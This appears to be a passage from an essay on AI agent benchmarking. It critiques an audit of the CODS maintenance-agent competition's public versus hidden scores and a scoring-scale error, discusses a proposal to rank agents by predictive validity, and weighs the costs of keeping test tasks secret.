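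In planning, the Spearman correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 teams, though an appendix gives 0.62. The 95% interval for 0.69 is about 0.36 to 0.87 by the usual approximation. In execution, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with an interval of about −0.64 to 0.45. This interval includes moderate positive correlations, so Patel and colleagues go too far when they conclude that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance.

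Noise could explain much of the mismatch in execution. On 11 pass-or-fail scenarios, a team with a 50% success rate would have a standard error of 15 percentage points. The overall winner, Smart Maintenance Crew, passed 8 public execution scenarios and 5 hidden ones, while two other teams went from 5 to 7. If overfitting were the main cause, the average should have fallen by more than the observed 1.4 points.

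**Overfitting or harder scenarios.** In planning, the average fell by 11.3 points, which could suggest overfitting but is not good evidence for it. One entry provides a rough control because its code was equivalent to the organizers' starter template, so it was essentially untuned. It tied for the highest public score, 72.7%, but scored 54.5% on the hidden scenarios, an 18-point drop that was larger than the average. Three heavily modified entries lost 9, 18 and 26 points. The hidden scenarios may have been harder, and choosing each team's best public result also favoured lucky scores. However, a single control on 11 scenarios cannot rule out overfitting.

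The template also works as a do-nothing test. Teams wrote instructions up to 12 times as long as the template without beating it on the public scenarios, so the public planning score could not reflect whatever they had improved.

**The component on the wrong scale.** Public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but *t-match* ran from 0 to 1. Its nominal weight of 10% therefore added at most 0.05 points per track. Correcting the scale would have changed the winner, as would weighting the two tracks equally:

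| Scoring rule | First | Second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel | 0.227 |
| Without *t-match* | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel | 0.230 |
| *T-match* on a scale of 0 to 100 | WaterLevel | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.126 |
| Equal weight for both tracks | WaterLevel | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.398 |

Third place was even closer. LostSouls beat BlueCube by 0.001 points, and without *t-match* and rounding the two teams would have tied exactly.

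Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking under 80 combinations of the execution track's weight and the scale of *t-match*. The official winner stayed first in 44% of them, and the average Kendall correlation with the official ranking was 0.61. The 44% is not the probability that the winner was the best team, because the combinations ranged from ignoring execution entirely to ignoring planning entirely, and few organizers would choose either extreme. Based on the published scores, with *t-match* as released, Smart Maintenance Crew beats WaterLevel only if execution has more than about 56% of the weight, and the official weight was 60%.

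All of these margins are smaller than the effect of luck. One extra pass on a public execution scenario added 3.3 points to the final score, more than 14 times the winning margin. The audit therefore supports calling the top two teams tied much more than it supports the idea that either had overfitted.

### Ranking by predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which has the same lead author as the CODS analysis, proposes a different basis for ranking. In it, Patel and colleagues argue that a leaderboard should be judged by its predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on material outside it. They propose three ways to measure this:

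- **Held-out scenarios.** Split the benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of categories in both parts, and compare the rankings. Failure is a serious warning, but success proves little.
- **Transfer between subsets.** Rank agents on five of the benchmark's six subsets, test them on the sixth, and rotate. This checks, for example, whether a ranking on chillers also holds for hydraulic pumps.
- **Perturbed wording.** Paraphrase the questions, rename equipment, express dates differently or add irrelevant details. An agent that can do the task should do equally well.

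Results from a related benchmark suggest that such changes can be severe. One agent's pass rate was 84.1% on bearings but 42.7% on motors, and vague questions in the style of a machine operator lowered a rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. However, these are drops in score rather than changes in ranking, and motors may be harder than bearings.

The correlation describes a whole leaderboard, so Patel and colleagues also propose a score for each agent:

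PV = α × mean score − β × variation in rank − γ × spread of scores.

The variation is the standard deviation of the agent's rank across the three kinds of test, and the spread is the interquartile range of its scores on individual scenarios. Patel and colleagues have not settled on the formula or its weights, but they plan to fit the weights on held-out scenarios so that the new ranking predicts the results of the other two tests. The spread works better for graded scores than for pass/fail ones, where it would drop from 1 to 0 as an agent's pass rate rose past 75%.

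Patel and colleagues name four conditions that should hold if they are right:

1. The Spearman correlation between ranks inside and outside the benchmark is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.
2. In at least 10% of held-out splits, agents in the top three drop out of the top five.
3. The correlation between an agent's average score and its variability outside the benchmark is above 0.2, so that high scorers are less stable.
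4. The top ten under the new score and the top ten under the average have a Jaccard overlap below 0.85. This is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet. Replacing one agent in the top ten is enough to meet the fourth, because two top tens that share nine agents have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. Noise alone can meet the first. If repeated runs of each test produce rankings that correlate at only 0.7, the two tests will correlate at about 0.7 even if they measure exactly the same ability. A fair trial would therefore compare the correlation between different tests with that between repeated runs of the same test.

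Patel and colleagues say they have not tested the proposal at scale and the existing evidence is too thin to confirm it. They treat the CODS execution result as suggestive only. For planning, the upper end of their interval is about 0.85, which is at their threshold. All their evidence comes from industrial maintenance, and none of it links a ranking to outcomes in real use, such as fewer false alarms. They promise to publish the position as refuted if the conditions fail in a controlled experiment.

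The idea is still useful without the composite score. Next to the ordinary average, a leaderboard could report how well its ranking predicts results on one new kind of material. Even this costs money, and Patel and colleagues warn that expensive tests could concentrate evaluation in wealthy institutions. They suggest the community maintain a shared set of perturbed questions, but if that set were public, developers could tune their agents to it too.

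### What secrecy costs

Most of these tests work only if developers don't know the new material in advance. Kapoor and colleagues recommend keeping held-out tasks secret because a developer can program the answers to known tasks into an agent. In principle, an agent that only looks up answers in a table could score 100% on many public benchmarks.

But outsiders cannot correct tasks they cannot see. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of the original benchmark, with 23 software engineers checking the ones that automatic audits had flagged. It repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together about two-thirds of the total, and strengthened the tests for the rest. If all the tasks had been secret, outsiders would have had to rely on the original designers to find these faults. Similarly, readers can check the *t-match* error in the CODS competition because the organizers released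 the scores and the formula.

Hidden tests also become less reliable over time because developers and agents learn from every score, as the fluid task on EdgeBench showed. An evaluator can slow this by reserving some material for a single use. *AIRA_2* (2026), a system of agents that do machine-learning research, separates its data this way. One hidden set guides the search for better programs, a second is used only to choose the final program, and a third measures the result, with its scores never shown to the agents. If performance drops between the sets, researchers can examine whether the search overfitted or the scores were noisy.

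Evaluators can also keep a test secret while it is in use and publish it when they replace it. Outsiders can then find its faults, though too late for anyone who relied on the old ranking. Before then, an independent auditor with confidential access could check samples of the tasks and verdicts. Others could look for errors in the method if evaluators published a sample made in the same way, but developers would also learn from it what kind of task to expect. Replacing the test repeatedly is expensive, and each new test may differ in difficulty, so the evaluator needs to run some agents or people who have seen neither test on both the old and new ones to keep the scores comparable.
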